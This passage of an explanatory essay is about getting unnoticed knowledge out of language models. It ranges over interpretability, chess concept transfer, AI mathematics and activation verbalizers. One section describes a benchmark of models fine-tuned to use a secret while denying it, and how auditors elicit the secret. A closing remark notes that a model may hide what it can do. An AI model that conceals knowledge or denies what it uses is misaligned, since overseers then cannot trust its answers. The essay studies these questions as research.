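There are also too few neurons for each rare pattern to have its own. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply posted under the name inneratom-ai (2026), measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to stay within the same 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest, where it was 21.5% of the total. The largest model therefore has about 1.3 million neurons, far fewer than the 165 million skills in the earlier reading example. Cammarata found that image models with less room used neurons for broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. A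 rare drug reaction might likewise share a neuron with every other drug reaction.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, partly supports Cammarata. Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. In at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. Making a model get a fact wrong usually took changes to many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. An unnoticed regularity could also be spread over many neurons, so that reading them one at a time would not reveal it even if each were easy to read.

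Shone and Dunlap interpreted what a neuron adds by using a lens that translates activations into words. The lens builds on *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), which found that language models keep a small set of concepts ready to put into words, alongside a much larger amount of processing that isn't ready to be put into words. Such a lens is likely to miss a concept that has no word.

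In a second article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text. These detectors generally did better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The detectors don't need labelled examples, but someone has to choose the neurons, and Shone and Dunlap chose theirs for concepts they already had in mind.

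Other researchers disagree about how much these methods reveal. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computations can be described with as few active neurons as sparse autoencoder features, but Templeton and colleagues had found randomly chosen neurons much harder to interpret than randomly chosen features. Both approaches may be useful because they examine different parts of the model. Templeton's autoencoders split up the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects concepts to overlap in the residual stream but not in the neurons. *Media Monitor* also reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center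 thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of how leading models work.

Nobody is close to a full list of a model's concepts. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's team, one of the main groups working towards such a list, has moved from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks towards research that could help with safety within about 18 months.

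### DNA fragments and Alzheimer's disease

One study went from a model's features to a testable medical hypothesis. The biotechnology company Prima Mente had built Pleiades, a model that can detect Alzheimer's disease from DNA in the blood. In January 2026, Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* described how the two companies worked out what the model was using to detect the disease.

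Pleiades is a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 1.9 trillion tokens of human DNA rather than prose. Each token is one letter of the genetic code or a mark for a methyl group, a small chemical tag that affects which genes are active. Dying cells release fragments of DNA into the blood, and each fragment carries information in its sequence, methyl groups and length. Prima Mente trained a classifier on the model's representations of fragments from 81 people, about half of whom had Alzheimer's.

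The researchers first trained probes, which showed that the model's last layer accurately encoded each fragment's length and methylation, and less accurately encoded where in the genome it came from. The probes could not show what information the model used to detect the disease, so the researchers next trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer and estimated how much each feature contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length.

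This surprised the researchers, because earlier work had linked Alzheimer's to methylation, not fragment length. The model also represented some lengths more distinctly than others, including 167 letters. That is about how much DNA wraps around one spool of protein in a cell, plus the stretch that links it to the next spool.

To test the idea without the model, the researchers computed seven measures of fragment length in 354 regions of the genome, or 2,478 candidates in all. They kept the 11 that were chosen in at least 90 of 100 random resamplings of the patients. A simple formula that weighted these 11 measures could then estimate whether someone had Alzheimer's. They tried it on 25 people from a second cohort:

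| Measures used | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Types of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

Fragment length did better than chance, but the test included only 25 people. If 12 of them had Alzheimer's, moving one of those 12 from the top of the ranking to the bottom would change the AUROC by about 0.08. The intervals for fragment length and methylation overlap too much to establish which is better.

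Goodfire also warns that fragment length might reflect how researchers collected the data rather than the disease. The second cohort makes this less likely, because it differed in age, method of diagnosis and possibly sample handling. The formula did no better than guessing on patients with Parkinson's disease (0.51), so it probably does not detect brain disease in general. Larger tests were under way when Goodfire published the results.

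Of the examples so far, this one comes closest to getting an unnoticed regularity out of a model and checking it. The researchers found a connection in the model that they had not expected and turned it into a formula that others can use without the model. But biologists already measured fragment length, and cancer researchers already used it for early detection, which helped the team decide what to measure. If the nine features had tracked a property that nobody had thought of, the researchers would have had nothing to correlate them with.

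### Searching a collection of texts

Researchers could use the same procedure on prose. They would run a language model over thousands of case reports and record which features were active in each. For each drug, they would look for features that were active more often than in reports on similar drugs, read the passages that activated them, and write down what those passages had in common. They could find a side effect such as loss of smell without having thought of it beforehand. A feature might respond both to "food tastes of nothing" and to a patient who did not notice burning toast, whereas a search for one symptom would not connect the two reports.

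Many of these leads would be false. If each unrelated feature had a one in 1,000 chance of passing the cut-off, a million features would produce about 1,000 false leads for a single drug. If the researchers split the reports in half and required a feature to pass in both halves, about one false lead would remain. This calculation assumes that the halves are independent, but reports from one hospital could share a quirk of wording that makes the same unrelated feature pass in both. The researchers would therefore still have to test the hypothesis on patient records, much as Goodfire tested fragment length on a second cohort.

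### Teaching new chess concepts to grandmasters

People may be able to learn a concept from a model even if nobody can put it into words. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried this with chess in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that plays chess better than any person, learned by playing against itself and never studied human games.

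The researchers began with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves, because whatever separated them was probably something advanced. In each position, AlphaZero's search considers many possible sequences of moves. Schut and colleagues compared the activations z⁺ along the best sequence with the activations z⁻ along a worse one, and looked for a direction v that explained the choice:

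minimise |v|₁, such that v · z⁺_t ≥ v · z⁻_t at every step t

|v|₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in v. Keeping this sum small leaves most of the numbers at zero, so the direction is as simple as possible. The search also has to exclude the all-zero v, which meets the condition trivially. When AlphaZero's plan was to avoid something, the researchers reversed the inequality.

Many of these directions would be useless or already familiar, so the researchers applied two filters. The first kept only concepts that could be taught. For each concept, the researchers found other positions that fitted it. They then took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version less than 20% of the time, trained it on some of these positions, and tested it on the rest. Training on a concept's own positions helped much more than training on random positions from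 AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

The second filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues collected AlphaZero's activations on positions from grandmasters' games and from its own games, then found a set of basic directions, u, for each. The novelty score of a concept is how much worse the human set reconstructs it:

novelty = min |v − Σ β_i u_i(human)|² − min |v − Σ γ_i u_i(AlphaZero)|²

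The β_i and γ_i are whatever weights give the closest match. A concept passed only if AlphaZero's set gave the closer match for every number of directions the researchers used. This filter removed another 27.1%, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates. It can show that a concept is unusual in recorded games, but it can't show that no player has thought of it.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on some of the remaining concepts. They next studied AlphaZero's solutions and finally attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. At no point did the researchers name or describe the concepts. The table gives the number of puzzles for which each player found AlphaZero's move:

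| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% correct to 47%. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster wanted to move a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke the opponent into advancing a pawn, then retreated the bishop to that square. The pawn move weakened the black king's defences just enough for White to give up its queen several moves later and come out ahead. The grandmaster called another idea from the same concept "not natural". Schut and colleagues tried to describe what the two puzzles had in common, but said their description might not capture it.

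The improvement is encouraging, but it does not establish that the players learned these particular concepts. They may have learned only to look for stranger moves, a possibility Schut and colleagues raise. The second set of puzzles may also have been easier. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions would have helped distinguish between these explanations.

Chess also makes this kind of teaching unusually easy. AlphaZero can supply a move for any position, and its results against other players show that its moves are strong. A language model that had learned an unnoticed side effect could supply typical case reports, and a doctor could learn to recognize similar ones, but the doctor would not know whether the reports reflected a real effect until someone checked new patients.

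Chess programs may contain other unfamiliar concepts. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a network that plays at grandmaster level. They could read human concepts, such as control of the centre, from its early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but from its deeper layers with only 50% to 65%. The deeper layers may use concepts that players lack, or they may represent familiar ones in a form that is harder to read.

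### Recognising the mathematics

Someone usually has to recognise what a network has learned before anyone can name or teach it. *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) illustrates this with a small network that researchers trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around, so that 9 + 5 is 2 on a 12-hour clock. The researchers found that the network had turned addition into rotation.

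In outline, a network can do this by giving each number a an angle, θ_a = 2πka/p, where p is the number of hours on the clock and k is a whole number that sets how fast the angle turns. It can add two angles by multiplying and subtracting their sines and cosines:

cos(θ_a + θ_b) = cos θ_a cos θ_b − sin θ_a sin θ_b

It then gives each possible answer c a score of cos(θ_a + θ_b − θ_c), which is highest when c is correct. For 9 + 5 with k = 1, the right answer, 2, scores 1, but its neighbours 1 and 3 each score 0.87. If the network adds the scores for k = 5 to these, the right answer has a total score of 2 and no other answer has a total above 1.

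Nobody had taught the network this method or expected it. The researchers could decode it because they knew Fourier analysis, which describes patterns as sums of waves, and recognised waves in the network. Park argues that they could not have decoded it without that knowledge. Someone without that training would have seen that the network always gave the right answer, but its tables of numbers would have looked arbitrary.

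Park's conclusion may be a little too strong. A patient observer who plotted the activations against the inputs might have noticed a regular rise and fall, and could have worked out some of the mathematics from there. But that observer would have been studying a tiny network that did only one thing, with the right answer to every possible question already known. People trying to decode an unnoticed regularity in a large language model would have none of these advantages.

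AI may supply some of the missing expertise, since a model can know more branches of mathematics than any one researcher. Park describes how, in May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points, using tools from the distant field of algebraic number theory. Nine mathematicians then checked the argument, simplified it and explained it in a companion paper. A model that can make such connections might also recognise a familiar structure in another model's activations. However, researchers studying activations would not have a written proof to start from, as the mathematicians did. If the structure belonged to mathematics that nobody had developed, someone would have to develop that mathematics first.

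### New words for machine concepts

Researchers could also give such concepts names. Schut and colleagues point out that ordinary words come from concepts people already have, so any description that uses them will resemble those concepts, and a truly new concept may need a new term. Researchers could choose a feature that nobody can describe, invent a word for it, and teach the word with passages that activate the feature and similar passages that do not. Doctors could then look for new cases, as they could once Raynaud's disease had a name.

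There may not always be one stable thing to name. Templeton and colleagues found that a single feature for San Francisco in their smallest autoencoder became two features in the next and eleven in the largest. A feature named in one autoencoder might have no counterpart, or several, in another. Researchers could reduce this risk by naming only concepts that they find in different autoencoders, and preferably in different models.

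People might also fail to learn the word. The chess players, who were among the best in the world, still missed more than half of the new puzzles after studying AlphaZero's solutions. For a medical concept, a practical test would be to teach the word to two groups of doctors separately and see whether both groups applied it to the same new cases.

Some of these words would turn out to be unnecessary because existing words already describe the concept. If the neuron for cats and cars was detecting a V shape, we can describe it without a new word, and the same is true of the wave in the addition network. It would make sense to show an unexplained feature to specialists in several fields before concluding that nobody has a name for what it tracks.

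Even a word that people use consistently could refer to something unimportant, such as how one hospital formats its reports. Doctors could test the word's value by applying it to new patients and checking whether it predicted outcomes they cared about, such as recovery, better than their existing categories.

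## Getting a model to state what it has learned

Someone who finds an unfamiliar concept inside a network still has to work out what it means. This would be easier if the model could state what it had learned, but for several years people wondered why models produced so little that was new. Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh’s Question* reproduces a passage in which the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel raised this with a scientist he was interviewing. Patel said that language models had memorised nearly everything people had written but had not made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". He thought that even a moderately intelligent person who remembered that much would notice that two things cause the same symptom, and from there might see a cure. Swanson had done roughly this with fish oil.

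Marginal Revolution is a blog by the economists Tyler Cowen and Alex Tabarrok. The post's writer had joked in 2023 that models probably had made such connections and "we just haven't asked them", but had since become less sure. Patel reported that nobody had given him a good answer.

The main difficulty may be knowing what to ask. Someone in 1985 who thought to ask a model about a link between fish oil and Raynaud's disease would already have made most of the discovery.

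### Asking about everything

One solution is to ask about every combination and keep the good answers. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, proposed this in *LLM Daydreaming* (2025) in response to Patel. Gwern thinks models lack two abilities that people have. They can't build on an idea they had yesterday, because their parameters are fixed after training. They also compute only when prompted, whereas people's minds wander and occasionally connect two things without trying to.

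Gwern's loop imitates a wandering mind. A program takes two random items from a store of facts and prompts a model for a connection that isn't obvious, such as an analogy or a hypothesis. It then uses a second prompt to get scores from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness. The program adds ideas that score well to the store and can later combine them with other items, so a connection between three things can build up from pairs. The loop depends on good ideas being easier to recognise than to produce.

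Nearly all pairs yield nothing useful, so the search takes a lot of computing. Gwern guesses, from how much the human brain seems to do in the background, that it might take up to about 20 times as much as the model's ordinary work. Restricting the search to topics near the user's own would reduce this, but the most distant pairs may be the ones that matter.

Wren's medical network has 6.4 billion possible pairs. If a model wrote 2,000 tokens about each, it would produce about 13 trillion tokens, roughly as much text as a large model trains on. Filtering that text is a bigger problem than writing it. If one pair in a million holds a real discovery and the filter wrongly passes 1% of the rest, people would have to sort through about 64 million worthless ideas to find at most 6,400 good ones.

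Sean Goedecke, a software engineer, had been trying to build something similar and described the results in *Practical notes on getting LLMs to generate new ideas*. He tried five of the leading models of early 2025, and they tended to make vague connections. Given fungal networks and touch screens, a model might suggest touch screens that "leverage the networked nature of mycelium", with no detail about what that would involve. The ideas improved when he restricted the facts to mechanisms and gave the system a specific problem to solve, though he found he could judge them only in a subject he knew well. Random facts were also hard to get, because the same prompt kept producing the same few, so he asked for twenty at a time about one discipline after another.

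Goedecke's rough prototype produced a few promising ideas that were new to him, but he did not report testing any of them. His trouble with random facts matters more here, because the loop can combine only what the model can already state. It therefore suits conclusions like Swanson's, whose premises are published separately. A side effect whose evidence is scattered across case reports would never enter the store, because no single fact expresses it.

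### Discoveries in 2026

Patel's complaint is now out of date, at least in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in about six months, during a wave of AI results, more than from 1992 to 2025. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, with the company's internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are spaced.

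The largest batch came from OpenAI, which in October released 722 papers on 372 open problems. The company had given its model about 4,000 problems, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). The papers fully solve 63% of the 372 and settle special cases of another 27%. Only 21% of the results are counterexamples, so the model did more than search for cases that break conjectures. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that a single agent working from a single prompt produced almost all of the results.

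OpenAI did little more than ask, so the joke that nobody had asked fits this fairly well. But mathematicians had written the questions, some more than a century earlier. Patel had wondered why models did not notice things by themselves, which a list of famous open problems does not test.

In November, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general models can design proteins using only reasoning and computer code. In the first laboratory experiment, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins, each meant to attach to one of five target proteins. Specialised models then worked out the amino-acid sequences and selected which candidates to test. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that 35 of the 322 proteins tested (10.9%) attached to their targets. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design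 program, had reported 19%. In a second experiment, GPT-6 models rewrote the binding loops of six small antibodies, and 128 of the 182 new versions attached.

In the first experiment, the number of successful proteins ranged from 18 for one target to one for another, according to oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026). To design them, the model must have learned something about how a protein's shape affects what it attaches to. Biochemists have described many of the regularities it used, and specialised programs had already learned others from data, so its success does not show that these regularities were unnoticed. The results do show that a model trained largely on text can apply such regularities to proteins that did not exist before.

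### Stored regularities or long reasoning

A model's new result is a case of latent knowledge only if the model had encoded the key connection during training, so that the right prompt was enough to bring it out. The model might instead have known only the standard techniques and found the connection by reasoning at length, trying and checking one approach after another.

A rough measure can separate the two. Suppose there are N possible approaches to a problem, all of which look equally good to someone who knows nothing, and that the model proposes the right one with probability p on a single attempt, before any reasoning. Finding the right approach takes log₂(N) bits of information, which split into two parts:

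log₂(N) = log₂(N × p) + log₂(1/p)

Picking out one approach from a billion takes about 30 bits of information. If the probability p that the model tries the right approach is one in 1,000, it already has about 20 of those bits and must find the other 10 by searching and checking, which takes around 1,000 attempts. If p were one in two, nearly all the information would have come from training. Real reasoning is more efficient than repeated guessing, because the model can use a failed attempt to choose the next one, but the measure still gives a sense of how much the model had to find.

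Nobody outside OpenAI can estimate p for the October results. Leech and colleagues point out that only ten of them came with the prompts and a compressed summary of what the model had tried. The other evidence suggests that the results depended heavily on reasoning. Each took an average of three hours of computing on an ordinary ChatGPT Pro account, which Leech and colleagues very roughly put at 1 to 20 million tokens, or as much text as 7 to 150 novels. An earlier set of ten results, from August, was similar. OpenAI put the cost of finding all ten solutions at about $2,000, as quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. The models of mid-2025 had read much the same mathematics, but their best-known achievement at the time was to match the world's top school students. The improvement over the following year probably came more from better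 reasoning than from new reading, though the newer models may also have encoded more of what they read.

Stored knowledge clearly mattered too. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a trick he had published, which replaces a curved space with an object from another field, ergodic theory. He then found it in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that, he writes, could hardly be further apart. One of the most important October papers, on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Both cases look like Swanson's discovery, in that the pieces were in print and nobody had joined them. But they don't show whether the model had associated Sauer's trick with those problems before it began, or found the connection after rejecting hundreds of other tricks.

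A model that appears to solve an open problem may be repeating a solution from its training text. Volunteers keep a public list of the problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős left open. They changed 111 of these to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, and Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that some had been solved years earlier without the list's editors knowing.

Several experiments could separate these explanations. Researchers could ask a model for its first idea on a problem 10,000 times, with no reasoning allowed, and count how often the key step came up. They could also ask a group of mathematicians for their first ideas, because a step that experts would also try early has already been noticed. They could retrain a smaller model without Sauer's papers and see whether it still found his trick. Finally, they could give an older model the key idea in the prompt. If it then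 finished the proof, that would suggest the hard part was finding the idea.

Switching reasoning on and off would be less informative, because reasoning also helps models recall stored facts, as the Gemini and Qwen experiments on factual questions showed. The protein results are ambiguous in the same way. 凤凰网 reports that, for one target, the model first proposed how the two proteins might fit together, then wrote and ran code to explore shapes that would fit that way. The proposal might reflect a stored regularity, but the model was plainly searching when it used the code. OpenAI also acknowledges that memorisation may have affected some of its computer benchmarks, according to oaoage.

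### Fine-tuning on a few examples

If a model has learned a regularity but answers from the official list of side effects, a little training might get it to use the regularity instead. Researchers could fine-tune it on 20 drugs, each labelled by whether it causes loss of smell, and then ask it about 1,000 others.

They would need to know that the training had brought the knowledge out and not put it in. Counting bits helps here as well. Twenty yes-or-no labels contain at most 20 bits. If half of the 1,000 other drugs cause the problem, a model that gets 80% of them right has about 278 bits of information about the answers:

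1,000 × [1 + 0.8 log₂(0.8) + 0.2 log₂(0.2)] ≈ 278

The labels are too few to have taught the model that much. The rest must have come from what the model learned earlier, or from some clue in the questions, such as similar endings on the names of the harmful drugs. To find out which, the researchers would have to try the same training on a model that had never read about these drugs and see whether it did nearly as well.

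The examples also have to come from known cases, so a fine-tuned model, like a probe, could learn to report what doctors believe. Side effects that doctors discovered only after the model's training text ended would make better examples.

Good recent evidence on this use of fine-tuning is scarce. The closest evidence comes from models that describe themselves. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises work by Plunkett and colleagues, who trained two OpenAI models to make choices using randomly generated weights. For example, a model choosing between flats might have to count size twice as heavily as price. Afterwards, the models could report their weights with some accuracy, which improved with further training. The researchers could check every answer because they had installed the weights themselves.

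### Asking a model about its own tendencies

Plunkett's models had not read a description of their weights, so they were reporting something they had learned only from examples. Betley and colleagues had earlier found the same with simpler tendencies. After training only on risky choices, a model would call itself "risk-seeking" when asked.

Asking a model to describe its learned tendencies could help researchers find unnoticed regularities. For example, a model may have learned to predict a loss of smell after reading a certain drug's name. A researcher could ask it which symptoms it predicts more often with this drug than with similar ones, without having to name any symptom. The researcher could then easily check whether the answer matches the model's predictions by measuring the probabilities it gives to each symptom in sample case reports. This check would not show whether the drug really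 has the effect.

Models seem to have some information about themselves that an outside observer lacks. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did after training on records of that behaviour. In other work, larger models estimated fairly accurately how likely their answers were to be right.

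Models may have only a limited ability to state what they have learned. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) got models to describe a learned behaviour after training only a rank-1 LoRA, the smallest kind. Adding a single steering vector to the activations reproduced most of the effect. But the ability did not appear for every behaviour, and the models represented it separately for each task.

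A single vector that shifts every answer towards risk is about as prominent as a tendency can be. A rare association from pretraining affects only a few predictions among billions, and these experiments give no evidence that a model can report one. If asked about a drug's side effects, for example, a model that couldn't report what it had learned would probably still answer, perhaps by listing the usual side effects of drugs in that class.

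### Putting activations into words

A second model can describe the first model's activations, so the first doesn't have to describe itself. *Activation Oracles* (2025) introduced models that take another model's activations and a plain English question as input, and answer the question. Researchers train them on questions with known answers, such as which words came next in the text.

These oracles make mistakes that are hard to spot. An oracle can fail to report a concept that an activation contains, and *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that an oracle's stated confidence does not reflect the uncertainty in its own activations. As a partial remedy, it cites asking several times and keeping only answers that mostly agree.

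In May 2026, a team at Anthropic removed the need for known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model together. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation h in place of a word and writes a short description z. The second, the reconstructor R, sees only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training reduces the squared error:

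loss = |h − R(z)|²

The design is that of a sparse autoencoder with English text in place of the list of features. To start with, both copies practised on summaries of the text that had led up to each activation, and a penalty during the main training discouraged the verbalizer from drifting into a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured success by comparing the average loss with the error from always guessing the average activation:

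variance explained = 1 − (average loss) / (error from guessing the average)

This rose from between 0.3 and 0.4 after the practice stage to between 0.6 and 0.8.

Such descriptions can help even when nobody knows what to look for. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to prompts written in English. The idea that the user's first language was Russian recurred in the descriptions well before the model wrote any Russian. This gave the researchers a hypothesis, which they confirmed when they searched the training data and found prompts that had been translated into English alongside replies that had not.

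The descriptions also contain false statements. For a passage about a royal dynasty, a description might name a king whom the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs over several neighbouring tokens. More training made the descriptions more informative, but *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that it did not make false claims rarer.

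Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object to judging a description by whether the reconstructor can recover the activation from it. A description can contain enough information to identify an activation without explaining it correctly. For example, "the drug has damaged the patient's sense of smell" might earn a high reward because the activation tracks something that usually goes with such cases, such as the style of reports about bad reactions. The usual test is to change the description, convert both versions back into activations and add the difference to the model's activations. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" in this way, the model switched to the new rhyme about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that this shows a causal connection, but not that the description correctly describes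 what the activation represents.

This objection seems right, and an unnoticed regularity would make the problem worse. A reader can compare a description of something familiar with the text or with common sense, but a description of a pattern that nobody knows would look much like a false claim. The method is also likely to leave such patterns out. A rare association might account for a thousandth of the variation in an activation, so the verbalizer would gain almost nothing by mentioning it and would do better to describe the topic and the writing style.

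Comparing two versions of a model could make rare patterns stand out more, because most of what the versions share would cancel out. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies the method to the difference between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. Autoencoders trained for the original model worked almost as well on lightly fine-tuned versions. In principle, researchers could train one version of a model with a collection of case reports and another without it, then read descriptions of how the two differ on each drug.

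### Models with a planted secret

Researchers need to know whether any of these methods finds what a model has learned. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a benchmark of models trained to use a piece of information while denying that they have it. One kind of model gave hints about a secret word. Another followed an instruction given in code, and a third answered questions as if the user was a woman (or, in another version, a man). The training text never stated the secret word or the user's gender, so the models had to infer them through out-of-context reasoning.

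A smaller model then acted as an auditor and tried to guess each secret, with or without help from an elicitation method. The most effective methods used only the model's inputs and outputs. With these methods, the auditor succeeded more than 90% of the time in two of the three settings, even on questions that the model was trained to deflect. The secret word was harder to get because training had suppressed it so strongly. Methods that read the activations, including sparse autoencoders, also helped in most settings, but less. As a control, the researchers gave the auditor the same kind of information from a model without the secret. This didn't help, except with the coded instruction, which the original model could already partly decode.

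Such tests can easily make a method look better than it is. In an earlier version, the researchers trained the word and gender models only on material related to the secret. The models' activations were then constantly biased towards the secret, and methods that read activations did unrealistically well on the secret word. Mixing in ten times as much unrelated conversation removed much of that advantage.

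Cywiński and colleagues taught their models each secret in a single round of fine-tuning, and they describe the secrets as simple. They also told the auditor what kind of secret to look for, but someone searching for an unnoticed regularity would not know whether it concerned a drug, a metal or a habit of speech.

The models in the benchmark had learned to withhold something they could easily put into words, so a method that got around the withholding revealed the secret. Training has not taught a model to hide a pattern it learned as an unnoticed side effect. The model may never have formulated the pattern as a statement, in which case such a method has nothing to reveal. A scattered regularity may also change only a few probabilities slightly, whereas a planted secret affects every relevant answer.

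The benchmark also cannot measure how often a method would invent something when there is nothing to find. Suppose researchers ask a model about 1,000 drugs, and the model has encoded an unnoticed side effect for 20 of them. A method that works 90% of the time finds 18. If it also confidently invents a side effect for 30% of the other 980 drugs, that adds 294 false answers, and only about 6% of its reports are true. Researchers who plant a secret already know the right answer, but here they would have to check all 312 reported side effects to find the 18 real ones.

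### Checking what a model states

Mathematics has advanced so quickly partly because checking a proof takes far less work than finding one. Leech and colleagues report that 42% of OpenAI's October results came with a complete proof in Lean, a computer language whose software checks every step. The check is valid regardless of how the model found the argument or whether anyone trusts the model. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*, Alpöge and Claude also posted a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and checking it took less than 48 hours.

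People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. That is easy for the October result on the zeta function, whose statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition, but could be hard for a problem that depends on pages of special definitions. Proofs without a computer check need more care. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three of its proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. A checked proof also doesn't give people the idea behind it. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) expects mathematicians to do many new things with the ideas in the 372 papers, if they come to understand them.

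Claims about the physical world need experiments, and calculation is a poor substitute. In *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences*, OpenAI wrote that computer tests of protein models often have limited value, because a better score may not mean a more useful protein. A laboratory can feasibly test whether 322 small proteins attach to their target, but those that do must then be tested for stability, safety and biological effect. Nobody could run a clinical trial for each of 312 suspected side effects, and it would be unethical to give people a drug just to see whether it harmed them.

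For those, researchers would have to use data that the model has not seen, such as patient records from after its training text ended. Detecting rare effects takes many records. If one patient in 10,000 loses their sense of smell without the drug and the drug doubles that rate, researchers need roughly 115,000 patients on the drug for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold. If they are testing 1,000 such claims and want only a 5% chance of even one false alarm, they need about 350,000 patients for each drug. Narrowing the list of claims before checking the records therefore reduces the number of patients needed for each test, as well as the number of tests.

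Sometimes researchers can't collect new data to test a model's claim. If doctors stopped prescribing a drug in 1960, the case reports in the training text may be all the evidence there is. Researchers could search hospital archives for paper records that nobody has digitised, since no model can have trained on those. They could also ask the model which reports support its claim and read them, which would at least show whether it had made something up. Getting the same answer from several models would add little, because they were mostly trained on the same text and could share the same mistake.

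When even the archives are gone, people can judge a claim by how often the model's similar claims have been right. If 30% of the side effects it proposed for drugs still in use turned out to be real, 30% is a reasonable first estimate of the share that are real for a drug no longer in use. The estimate becomes less reliable the more the two groups of drugs differ. Doctors in the 1950s wrote up their patients differently, and fewer of their reports may have reached the training text, so the true figure for the old drug could be much lower.

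## What unnoticed knowledge means for safety

Researchers looking for an unnoticed side effect want to get as much as they can out of a model. Developers sometimes want to limit what a model reveals, for example if it might help someone make a biological weapon. Both need to know why a model doesn't give an answer. It may never have learned the fact. It may have learned the fact but fail to state it because nothing in its training connected the fact with the question. Or it may withhold the fact, because developers trained it to refuse or because it is trying to hide what it can do. Someone who asks once and gets no useful answer can't tell which of these is true.

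### Deleting a fact but leaving the hints

The experiments on hidden cities suggest that deleting a fact from the training text may not be enough to keep a model from learning it. In those experiments, models identified a city from thousands of distances, although no document named it. Similarly, if a developer deleted every sentence stating that a drug causes loss of smell, a model might still learn the link from the case reports that remained. Evidence for a dangerous fact could be scattered through harmless papers in the same way.

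A model can also learn more from stray fragments of text than their number suggests. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) gives the example of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. It was trained on English documents, a few of which quoted some French, and people could still get basic French out of it with the right prompt.

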